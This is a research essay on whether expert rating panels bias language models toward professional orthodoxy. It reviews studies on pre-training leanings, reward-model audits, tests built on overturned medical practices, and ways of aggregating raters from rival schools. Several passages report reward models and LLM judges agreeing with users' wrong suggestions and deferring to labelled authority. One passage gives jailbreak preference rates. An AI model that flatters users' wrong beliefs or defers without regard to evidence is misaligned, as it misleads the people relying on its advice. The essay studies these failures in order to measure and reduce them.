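Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, provided the best-known early evidence. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models that had only been pre-trained answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered more like people who were liberal, well educated and well paid.

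That shift matched the published demographics of OpenAI's crowd workers, many of whom were young and had degrees. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that they could not show the workers caused it, because OpenAI had not made public the data or the workers behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model did not shift in the same way. One of the OpenAI models typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even on questions that divide the public. Strong optimisation pressure would produce that pattern, though the study did not test whether it was the cause.

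A more recent experiment controlled whose ratings a model received. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related subjects from a shared pool. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, such as liberals and conservatives, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

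Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings made models about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. These differences were small but consistent across the seven models.

Conservatives gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberals did, yet the models trained on liberals' ratings were more emotionally aware. The models therefore did not simply copy their raters' opinions. Stricter raters seem to have had more effect on the models, so a panel's influence may depend as much on the answers it marks down as on those it rates highly. The experiment is only indirect evidence about professional doctrine, because the ratings concerned manner and offensiveness.

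Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover between the two qualities they measured. For instance, training on women's ratings of toxicity did not noticeably change emotional awareness. But Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found wider effects after training a model to prefer either coastal or Southern American sports teams. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually to similar positions with no clear political direction. Ratings from cardiologists could similarly change a model's answers on subjects the cardiologists never saw, and not necessarily towards the cardiologists' own views.

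### The part played by pre-training

A model may favour orthodoxy before any expert rates its answers. Models learn from a great many textbooks, guidelines and journal articles, which mostly express the accepted view of their field. There is direct evidence that political leanings start this early. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the training collections of open-source models leaned to the left. The political stances in these texts correlated strongly with the models' own, and in most models the correlation was already present before later training.

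Reward models also start out with leanings, because developers usually build them from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. On average, five of the ten top-scoring words in the Gemma group concerned relationships and none concerned achievement.

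The pattern also appeared when researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, so differences in the raters could not explain all of it. The gap narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it levelled off without closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000. Qwen models still differed from the other two families after that many. An outside pair of reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method included a step that may have preserved it.

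Few expert panels produce close to 100,000 comparisons, and even MultiPref has only about 10,000. If professional leanings behave like these general values, the choice of starting model could matter more than the choice of panel. Whether they do is very uncertain, because preferring "love" to "freedom" in one-word answers is very different from preferring one treatment to another. A specialised panel may also influence a model's answers to the narrow questions it rates more than a general collection influences its broad values.

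Between pre-training and the ratings, developers usually train the model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through this process and found that supervised fine-tuning generally established their values, which later training on preferences rarely changed. The shift that Santurkar and colleagues saw could have come from this stage, because feedback-trained models had often also learned from example answers. Experts can influence this stage too; OpenAI's clinicians, for example, wrote ideal answers as well as rating responses. A panel's orthodoxy could therefore enter a model through the answers the panel writes, even if its ratings have little effect.

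*Value Drifts* also trained models on artificial preference data in which the researchers controlled the values, and found that different training methods gave different results from the same data. So a panel's ratings alone don't determine how much a model's values change.

Xiao and colleagues' formula shows how a leaning from pre-training combines with the panel's. Suppose a pre-trained model gives the orthodox answer 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. A panel with no preference leaves the figure at 90%, whatever β is. A panel that picks the orthodox answer 60% of the time raises it to 93% at β = 1, so most of the model's orthodoxy would have been there without the panel. A panel that picks the unorthodox answer 60% of the time lowers it to 86% at β = 1 and to 14% at β = 0.1.

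Training a model less strongly on a panel's ratings limits the harm a biased panel can do, but it also preserves more of what the model absorbed from its training text. If an expert-trained model favours orthodoxy, comparing it with the same model before the experts' ratings can show whether the ratings made it more orthodox. If the two are equally orthodox, a more diverse panel may do little unless its members actively prefer the neglected answers and the training is strong enough for those preferences to change the model.

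## Testing for a leaning toward orthodoxy and weighing its cost

To find out whether a panel has made a model more orthodox, a developer needs a way to measure orthodoxy. Standard sycophancy tests don't measure it, but the developer can borrow much of their method.

### Why a sycophancy test misses the leaning

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five public reward models. To test for sycophancy, they kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. They then added a line in which the user suggested either a right or a wrong answer, and recorded how often the model's preference matched the suggestion. A reward model unaffected by the suggestions would match all the right ones and none of the wrong ones.

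| Reward model | Agreed with right suggestions | Agreed with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 72.2 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 58.5 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 41.3 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 40.9 points |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% | −3.1 points |

The AllenAI model looks nearly perfect on correct suggestions, but it also followed most of the incorrect ones. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better with correct suggestions than with incorrect ones.

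The audit changes only the user's opinion, so it would miss a leaning that is the same for every user. A reward model that gave a fixed bonus to every answer recommending cognitive behavioural therapy for depression could get a perfect score, especially if members of the profession had written the answer key.

A test for orthodoxy can use the audit's basic method of changing one thing at a time and counting warranted and unwarranted agreement separately, but it has to vary the answers rather than the user.

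### Answers that differ only in school or source

A tester could write three versions of an answer about depression that differ only in whether they credit the advice to a national psychiatric association, a little-known clinic or no one. Any difference in score would then come from the attribution. The tester could do the same with a second answer that recommends another established therapy and matches the first in length, tone and quality of evidence. Comparing all six versions would distinguish a preference for one school of therapy from deference to an institution.

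Researchers have run the source half of this test on LLM judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. On everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as written by an expert and the second as by an unknown author than when the labels were swapped. Labelling the answer as written simply by a human produced a shift of 7 points. Judges also favoured answers labelled as recent, though their written reasons rarely mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the same study, reports that GPT-4o's preference for answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950 reached 16 points on LitBench, a collection of creative writing, while Gemini's was 4.

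The preference for experts is easier to defend than the one based on a story's date, because an expert's explanation is more likely to be correct, while a date is weak evidence of quality. As with the economists who saw swapped names, a tester has to consider how much a source should count before calling deference to it a bias. The source should count for less when an answer gives its evidence, so matched answers should include that evidence.

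Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims paired with real and invented citations. Adding any citation, real or invented, made the models produce more false statements, but the prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. A test that compared only famous sources with obscure ones could miss an effect of citing anything at all, so the version with no source is needed.

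Testers can have a language model write the matched versions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a prompt for adding invented citations and scholarly jargon to an answer without changing its factual claim. That study also rewrote the correct answers to sound casual or hesitant, which suits its aim of making judges fail. A test for orthodoxy should change only one of the two answers, or testers won't know which change affected the score.

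Hesitant wording is particularly likely to distort these tests. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included such a phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Many tests of orthodoxy would compare a confident recommendation with an answer that calls the treatment unproven. A reward model with no bias toward orthodoxy might still score the confident answer higher because it penalises doubt. To correct for this, a tester could measure the same penalty on questions where no school of thought is involved, such as the capital of a country, and subtract it.

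Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to length and to the writing style of particular language models, so one model should write both versions. An LLM judge's verdicts can also depend on the format of its reply. *Whose Gold?* reports that when the same judge gave a bare score instead of a structured reply, its verdicts in the two formats matched on only 47.2% of items. A before-and-after comparison is therefore valid only if the format stays the same.

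### Rival schools with an answer key

Research has produced an answer to some disputes between schools of thought. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, each stating whether one thing raised or lowered another. Without seeing the results, four language models predicted what an economist who favours government intervention would expect and what one who favours markets would expect. The two expectations differed on 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one side on 878 of these. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of the classifications and accepted more than 93% of them.

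Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence supported the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it supported the market one. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate when the evidence supported the interventionist expectation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had small gaps the other way. When the researchers matched the two groups of questions by topic and difficulty, the average gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5.

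Good guessing could explain most of this apparent loyalty to a school. The interventionist side was right on 57.7% of the 878 findings. Suppose a model knows the answer to 32% of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time because it has learned how often journal findings support that side. It would be right on 71% of the questions where the interventionist side was correct and 61% of the others, which is almost exactly the gap that Lee and colleagues observed. When the real models sided with either school, they chose the interventionist answer 59.5% of the time, only slightly more often than it was correct.

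This calculation leaves out answers that matched neither school, and it can't prove that the models were guessing. But it shows why a tester should supply the relevant evidence with each question, so that a model has less need to rely on a school's record. The results also don't measure orthodoxy itself, because both kinds of economist publish in leading journals. Since the answer key comes from those journals, any error that mainstream economists share would count as correct.

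The gap ranged from 1.0 point on trade to 20.2 points on healthcare. A developer who tested only trade would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Questions on which the consensus later changed

The medical profession has changed its mind many times. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, listed 396 established practices that were no better in trials than an older or lesser alternative. Systematic reviews (structured summaries of all the relevant studies) confirmed the result for 209 of these practices, which would make the safest test questions.

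One entry concerns thigh-length compression stockings for people who have just had a stroke. National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots in the legs, though few trials had tested them on stroke patients. In 2009 a trial with about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more adverse events, which affected 5% of patients who wore them and 1% of those who didn't.

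A tester could write two answers dated 2008 and give the reward model only the evidence available then. One answer recommends the stockings without reservation, and the other describes them as standard but unproven after a stroke. The second answer fits the evidence better, and would have done so even if the trial had later shown that the stockings worked. A test that rewarded whatever turned out to be true would also reward lucky guesses, so ideally the people deciding which answer the old evidence supported wouldn't know the trial's result.

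Most models do know that the consensus turned against the stockings. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. All 12 models tested had perfect or near-perfect scores on medical reversals that predated their training by years. A model that rejects the stockings today is repeating the current consensus, so its correct answer isn't evidence of independence. On recent medical reversals, accuracy dropped to 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. Those mistakes aren't evidence of flattery either, because the models' training data may not have included the reversals.

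Telling a model to answer as if it were 2008 probably won't solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old evidence under two dates, one when it was still valid and one after it had been replaced. Changing the date alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. So models can follow an explicit rule about time, but they don't reliably infer one from the date. It is cleaner to use reversals that happened after a model's training data ended, and to check whether the model's confidence fits the evidence available before the reversal.

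### What models do with changed medical advice

Several studies report that models repeat outdated medical advice, but this is not necessarily evidence of orthodoxy. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions on which Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, had changed its verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, but picking at random among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) would give the outdated one a third of the time. In 237 of the 512 cases, the outdated verdict was that there wasn't enough information, and a model that repeats it is being too cautious rather than favouring an established treatment.

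The study is more useful on where old beliefs come from. In the open training data of one model, OLMo 2, older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than recent ones, presumably because people had more time to cite and discuss them. This suggests the old beliefs come from pre-training rather than from ratings.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, so that ignorance of the new evidence could not explain a failure to update. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9% of them in its advice. Among revisions that replaced one recommendation with another, the small model Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% and fully incorporated 41.1%.

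Most of these failures didn't come from keeping the old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and many of the other incomplete answers left out a detail or a condition. Outdated content was more common when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). We would expect some difference, because an addition leaves less to discard. Still, a test for orthodoxy should include changes of certainty, because a model can favour its panel by stating the right conclusion too confidently.

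Models also abandon correct answers easily. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one outdated document for each medical question that it had answered correctly without help, and it changed 74 of 83 answers to wrong ones. Other models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. A model this easily swayed by documents will look orthodox if its search system mostly finds old guidelines, even though it isn't stubbornly orthodox. Testers should therefore evaluate the reward model and the finished product separately.

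A model may give useless answers if a tester simply asks it how strong the evidence for a claim is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to place medical claims in one of four grades of evidence. Among those that gave usable replies, the typical model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple statistical tool applied to the models' internal activity reached 47%, though it relied largely on the wording of the claims. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a tester learns more from which answer a model prefers than from its rating of the evidence.

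*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) found that models were not sceptical enough of findings from poor studies, and that even GPT-4.1 agreed with the systematic reviews only 60% of the time. A model that accepts weak studies will accept weak orthodox studies too, so without a matched set of weak unorthodox studies, a tester could mistake general credulity for a leaning toward orthodoxy.

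### Questions on which the consensus is right

A model that always sided with dissenters would get every overturned practice right, but it would also tell parents that the measles vaccine causes autism. The test therefore needs about as many questions on which strong evidence supports the consensus as questions on overturned practices. Each consensus question should include a well-written dissenting answer, and the tester should report the results for the two sets separately. For example, among the reward models that Fein and colleagues audited, the AllenAI model ranks first when judged only on right suggestions but third when judged on the difference between right and wrong ones.

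The two sets of questions must also be written in the same style. In Tayebi Arasteh's collection, every true claim with a high grade of evidence came from one official list of recommendations, and every false one came from the catalogue of reversed practices. The two sources have different writing styles, so a program could separate true from false without knowing any medicine, and the study treats that result as an artefact. A test that took its settled questions from guidelines and its overturned ones from Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list would have the same flaw. To avoid it, one writer should rewrite all the questions in a single format.

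A leaning toward orthodoxy may be hard to remove without also damaging justified deference. Fein and colleagues reduced several simple biases, including a length bias and a bias against expressed doubt, by deleting one direction from a reward model's internal activity. But they could not use this method to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. Deference to a profession may be just as hard to separate from knowledge, though nobody seems to have tried the method on it.

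### The same model with different raters

The tests so far can show that a model leans towards orthodoxy, but not that its expert raters are responsible, since the leaning may have come from pre-training. To isolate the raters' effect, a developer would train two reward models, one on crowd labels and the other on expert labels, with the same starting model, answer pairs and settings. If the model trained on expert labels scored orthodox answers higher than the other model did when the evidence didn't justify it, the labels would be the likely cause. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

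Random labelling errors shrink every score gap that a reward model learns, including the gap between orthodox and unorthodox answers. If crowd labels are noisier than expert labels, the crowd-trained model will look less orthodox only because all its score gaps are smaller. A tester could correct for this by dividing each model's orthodoxy gap by its gap between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one.

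No one appears to have published this experiment, perhaps because few collections of ratings allow it. Of the four that *Whose Gold?* examined, two cannot be used even to compare labels. PRISM assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people rated the same answers, and HelpSteer2 released combined scores without identifying the raters. MultiPref has both kinds of label for every comparison, so the basic experiment is possible now. But its two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, and a general collection probably contains few pairs in which the two answers come from different schools of thought. A developer would do better to commission a few thousand such pairs and have both groups label them.

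*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* includes the comparison most similar to the test proposed here. It compared medically trained models with the general models they were built from, and the medical training did not improve performance. Both designs hold the starting model constant, but the paper's comparison changes the training material rather than the raters and measures accuracy rather than orthodoxy.

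### When the leaning costs more than the expertise saves

Even a confirmed leaning may be worth accepting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an expert-trained model is right on 95% of the questions where the professional consensus is right, and on 10% of those where it is wrong. A crowd-trained model is right on 80% and 30%. If p is the share of questions on which the consensus is wrong, the expert-trained model's overall advantage is

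0.15 × (1 − p) − 0.20 × p = 0.15 − 0.35p

This reaches zero when p is 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. Below that, the expert-trained model gives more right answers.

But some mistakes matter more than others. If the consensus is wrong on 500 of 10,000 questions (5%), the expert-trained model gets 1,425 more of the other 9,500 right than the crowd-trained model does, and 100 fewer of the 500. The crowd-trained model would be the better choice only if each of those 100 questions mattered about 14 times as much as one of the 1,425.

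| Consensus wrong on | Expert-trained model right | Crowd-trained model right | How many times as much a missed case must matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of questions | 94.2% | 79.5% | 74 |
| 5% | 90.8% | 77.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 86.5% | 75.0% | 6.8 |
| 24% | 74.6% | 68.0% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 1.1 |

The result depends heavily on the crowd-trained model being right on 30% of the questions where the consensus is wrong. Lay raters who disagree with a mistaken profession may just be guessing, and guesses are sometimes right. If the model were right on only 15% of those questions, a missed case would have to matter 57 times as much, rather than 14, at a 5% error rate. If the experts could raise their own figure from 10% to 20% without losing accuracy elsewhere, the 14 would double to about 28.

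The relevant p is the share of users' questions on which the profession is wrong, which may be quite different from the share of the profession's beliefs that are wrong. It is low for a model that mostly answers questions about fevers and drug doses, and probably higher for one that advises on treating depression or on what will happen to the economy. A single calculation for "medicine" or "economics" would hide this variation.

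### How often the consensus turns out to be wrong

The most quoted figure for medicine comes from *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), which reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) found it no better than a lesser alternative, while 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. At a 40% error rate, the two models in the example would be almost level.

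A larger search by Herrera-Perez and colleagues gives a lower rate. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices in three journals. Of these, 1,373 tested something new and 1,644 tested established practice. The 396 reversals are 24% of the trials of established practice.

Both figures overstate how often doctors are wrong, because researchers run trials on practices they already doubt. Nobody runs a trial that withholds antibiotics from patients with bacterial meningitis, so this sound practice is never counted. Leading journals may also prefer to publish trials that overturn a practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 established practices are wrong, and researchers test 30 of those but only 47 of the 950 sound ones. Even if every trial gives the correct result, 39% of the tested practices will fail, though only 5% of all practices are wrong.

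Successive editions of guidelines cover a wider range of beliefs. According to Internal Medicine World Report, Neuman and colleagues followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American cardiology guidelines. The next editions kept 495 of them (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%) and omitted 67 (11%). Outright reversals are rarer. In *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) found only 11 in 129 guidelines with more than one edition. A guideline usually contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be far lower than 11 in 129. But their strict definition of a reversal excluded cases where a new recommendation replaced the old one.

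These lower figures may understate the problem, because a profession seldom reverses a belief that nobody has tested. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of 76 heart guidelines issued from 2013 to 2024, found that 46.0% of the recommendations rested on expert opinion and only 14.1% on the highest level of evidence. Some of the untested advice is surely mistaken and will stay in the guidelines until someone tests it.

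A changed verdict also doesn't always mean that the earlier one was wrong. Vladika and colleagues found that Cochrane had changed its verdict on 512 of the 1,535 questions it had reviewed more than once, or a third. The most common change was from too little evidence to a definite conclusion, which doesn't contradict the earlier verdict.

For ordinary medical questions, an error rate of about 5% to 10% seems a reasonable guess, though nobody has measured it. At that rate, the expert-trained model would be the better choice unless a missed case matters roughly 7 to 14 times as much as an ordinary mistake. Decisive trials are rarer in fields such as economics and psychotherapy, so a mistaken consensus can last longer and the error rate is even harder to estimate.

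### The same mistake repeated to everyone

A missed case could matter that much if the same mistake reaches everyone. Suppose two doctors each give wrong advice on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, a patient who consults both will get wrong advice from both only 1% of the time. If their errors come from the same mistaken beliefs, this happens 10% of the time, and the second opinion doesn't help. A model that has learned those beliefs will make the same errors.

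Disagreement also helps a profession discover its mistakes. In the 1990s some doctors prescribed women hormones to protect the heart and others didn't, which gave researchers groups to compare and a reason to run a proper trial. If every doctor and patient had received the same confident recommendation for hormones from a model, fewer women might have gone without them and fewer people might have thought the question worth testing. The mistake could then have taken longer to correct.

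A crowd-trained model also repeats its mistakes to everyone, but its unorthodox mistakes conflict with doctors' advice and textbooks, so other people have a chance to catch them. When an expert-trained model repeats an orthodox mistake, a doctor is likely to confirm it.

This advantage is smaller than it first appears. Suppose doctors talk patients out of half of a crowd-trained model's unorthodox advice. Patients then avoid half of its bad advice where the consensus is right, but also miss half of its good advice where the consensus is wrong. If doctors treat the expert-trained model's unorthodox advice the same way, its gains and losses in the example both halve, and the ratio stays at 14. The ratio falls only if doctors reject a larger share of the bad unorthodox advice than of the good, for example because the model's answer prompts them to look up the evidence.

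The extra harm from a shared mistake therefore depends mainly on how long it lasts and how much harm it does each year. A shared mistake that lasted five times as long as a scattered one and did three times as much harm each year would do 15 times as much harm in total, just enough to reverse the conclusion at a 5% error rate. Those multipliers are implausible for a harmless but useless vitamin, but they may be too low for a drug given to millions of healthy people.

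A single model can be corrected faster than a profession. Herrera-Perez and colleagues observe that doctors abandon an established practice slowly and with resistance. A developer can correct a widely used model in one update, but someone first has to notice the mistake, and the developer then has to check that the model no longer gives the old advice.

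## Recruiting rival schools and keeping their judgements apart

When all the experts on a panel share a mistake, none of them can catch it, so it gets into the model. Recruiting some experts who don't share it can help, but the usual training methods lose much of the benefit by merging everyone's ratings afterwards.

### Why a larger panel stops helping

Suppose several experts score the same answer, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Let s² be the variance of one expert's errors (their average squared size, if they average zero over many answers). Let c be the correlation between two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The mean of n experts' scores then has an error variance of

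s² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

Squaring the sum of the n errors shows why. The result contains n squares of a single expert's error, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) products of two different experts' errors, each averaging cs². Dividing the total by n² gives the formula.

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but c stays. If c is 0.3, even an unlimited panel has an error variance of 0.3s², the same as 3.3 fully independent experts would have. Suppose half the panel comes from a rival school, and errors correlate at 0.3 within each school but only 0.1 between them. The table shows how many independent experts would match each panel.

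| Experts on the panel | All from one school | Half from each of two schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 5.0 |

With the correlations assumed here, eight experts from two schools provide more information than any number from one. The correlations are invented, but the advantage of using two schools holds whenever experts share more errors with their own school than with the other.

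A rival school can improve the result even if its raters are less accurate. A very large panel from one school still has an error variance of 0.3s². If a second school's errors are unrelated to the first's, giving the two schools equal weight reduces the error variance when the second school's remaining variance is below 0.9s², three times the first's, and increases it when that variance is higher.

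### What the jury theorem requires

The French mathematician Condorcet published a similar result about votes in 1785. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which a group chooses between two options by majority vote. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of the others, a larger group is more reliable and a huge one is almost infallible. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time in a group of five and 92% in a group of eleven.

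Experts who never speak to each other can still violate the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods make votes correlate. Doctors in 1995 had largely read the same observational studies about hormones, so a hundred of them were much less informative than a hundred independent witnesses.

Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of being right on nine questions in ten. On the tenth, a belief common in their school misleads them, and the chance falls to 20%. Moving from one expert to a majority vote of eleven raises overall accuracy from 74% to 89%, but lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 20% to about 1%.

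Adding a second school with different blind spots lets the developer see which questions are in dispute. If each school makes up half of a large panel, a question that misleads only one of them produces roughly a tie. Majority voting is no more accurate overall, because the panel also ties on questions that the first school alone would have got right. With three schools of equal size, if a question misleads only one, the other two outvote it.

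The same problem affects panels of LLM judges. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a study of voting among language models, cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that highly correlated errors can make majority voting lock in wrong answers. Using three judges from different companies doesn't help much if they were trained on similar text.

### How pooling undoes the recruiting

A majority vote can discard the expertise that a developer recruited. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents played different specialists. The radiology agent correctly answered that a scan showed enlarged ventricles, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents answered that it did not. The system went with the majority without checking the image again.

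Reward models do something similar even when nobody holds a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference training ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. Under this rule, an answer's rank depends on its chance of beating the other answers, averaged across judges, and hardly at all on how much better or worse it is for each person.

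They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students. The poorer students badly need the information, but they are outnumbered, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant.

To measure the effect on a minority, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, then trained one reward model on everyone's choices. The reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of the minority's choices when the groups were equal in size, 48.8% when the majority was twice as large, and 42.0% when it was ten times as large, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

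Optimisation pressure makes the loss worse. If a panel is 80% orthodox and 20% from a rival school, and each expert chooses their own school's answer 90% of the time, the orthodox answer wins 74% of comparisons. It would win 90% if the whole panel were orthodox. By the formula given two sections earlier, a model that starts from an even split and is trained at β = 0.5 would give the orthodox answer 89% of the time with the mixed panel and 99% with the orthodox one. At β = 0.1, it would give that answer more than 99.9% of the time with either panel. A panel split equally between the schools would leave the model wherever pre-training put it.

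Reward models may also be least dependable on the answers that divide a panel. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models and four LLM judges. The scores followed average human ratings less closely where people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations tend to weaken when the answers have similar average ratings. The raters were not rival professionals, but pairs that split two competent schools are likely to combine disagreement with similar overall ratings.

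The same study found that different models write very similar answers. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river", along with a smaller group of metaphors about weaving. If every candidate answer about depression recommends the same therapy, recruiting therapists from a rival school will achieve little unless they also write some of the answers.

### Choosing whose votes count

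Jury learning keeps raters separate and makes the developer decide how much each group should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built it to detect abusive online comments. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item.
2. The developer specifies a jury, for example six seats for one school of therapists and six for another.
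3. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters of the required kinds and predicts their verdicts.
4. It combines the verdicts into one result and shows how each juror voted.

When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the system's classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one answer for everyone. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. A developer could use this to check whether an answer about depression passes only because cognitive behavioural therapists make up most of the jury.

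A small school can therefore have more influence than its size would give it. But the jury still combines its votes, so a school with two of the twelve seats will usually be outvoted. The method also needs enough ratings from each person to predict their views, and it can't represent a school from which nobody was recruited. The study's raters weren't judging a chatbot's medical advice, where reasons are harder to predict than reactions to an insult.

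### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a different approach that works even if the developer has not recorded who gave each rating. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is narrower for an answer that everyone finds mediocre than for one that some raters love and others hate.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which. When trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, the model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two combined, which suggests that raters were applying different standards. A developer who saw a similar drop after adding a second school would have reason to think the schools disagree, but couldn't tell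 from the drop who disagreed or why. Careless rating also lowers the figure.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a cautious rule that scores each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the cautious rule reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

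That is a good result for safety, but the rule could be bad for a minority school. Suppose four-fifths of a panel rates an answer 5 and the rest rate it 1, while everyone rates a vaguer answer 3. The first answer ranks higher on the average (4.2 against 3), but the vaguer one ranks higher if the score is taken from the bottom of the range. The rule lets a small group block answers it dislikes, but doesn't help it get its own answer accepted, because the majority can block that too.

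### Protecting the smaller school

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from Chakraborty and colleagues, does this without asking raters which group they belong to. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. In the researchers' tests, it had sorted all the raters correctly after the fourth round. The method then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

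In one test, a model trained on pooled ratings with a ten-to-one majority beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin model scored 57.5% and 60%. The minority's figure rose by 15 points and the majority's did not fall, which is possible when one answer can give both groups what they want. In another experiment, for example, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. It is harder to satisfy two schools that disagree about whether a treatment works.

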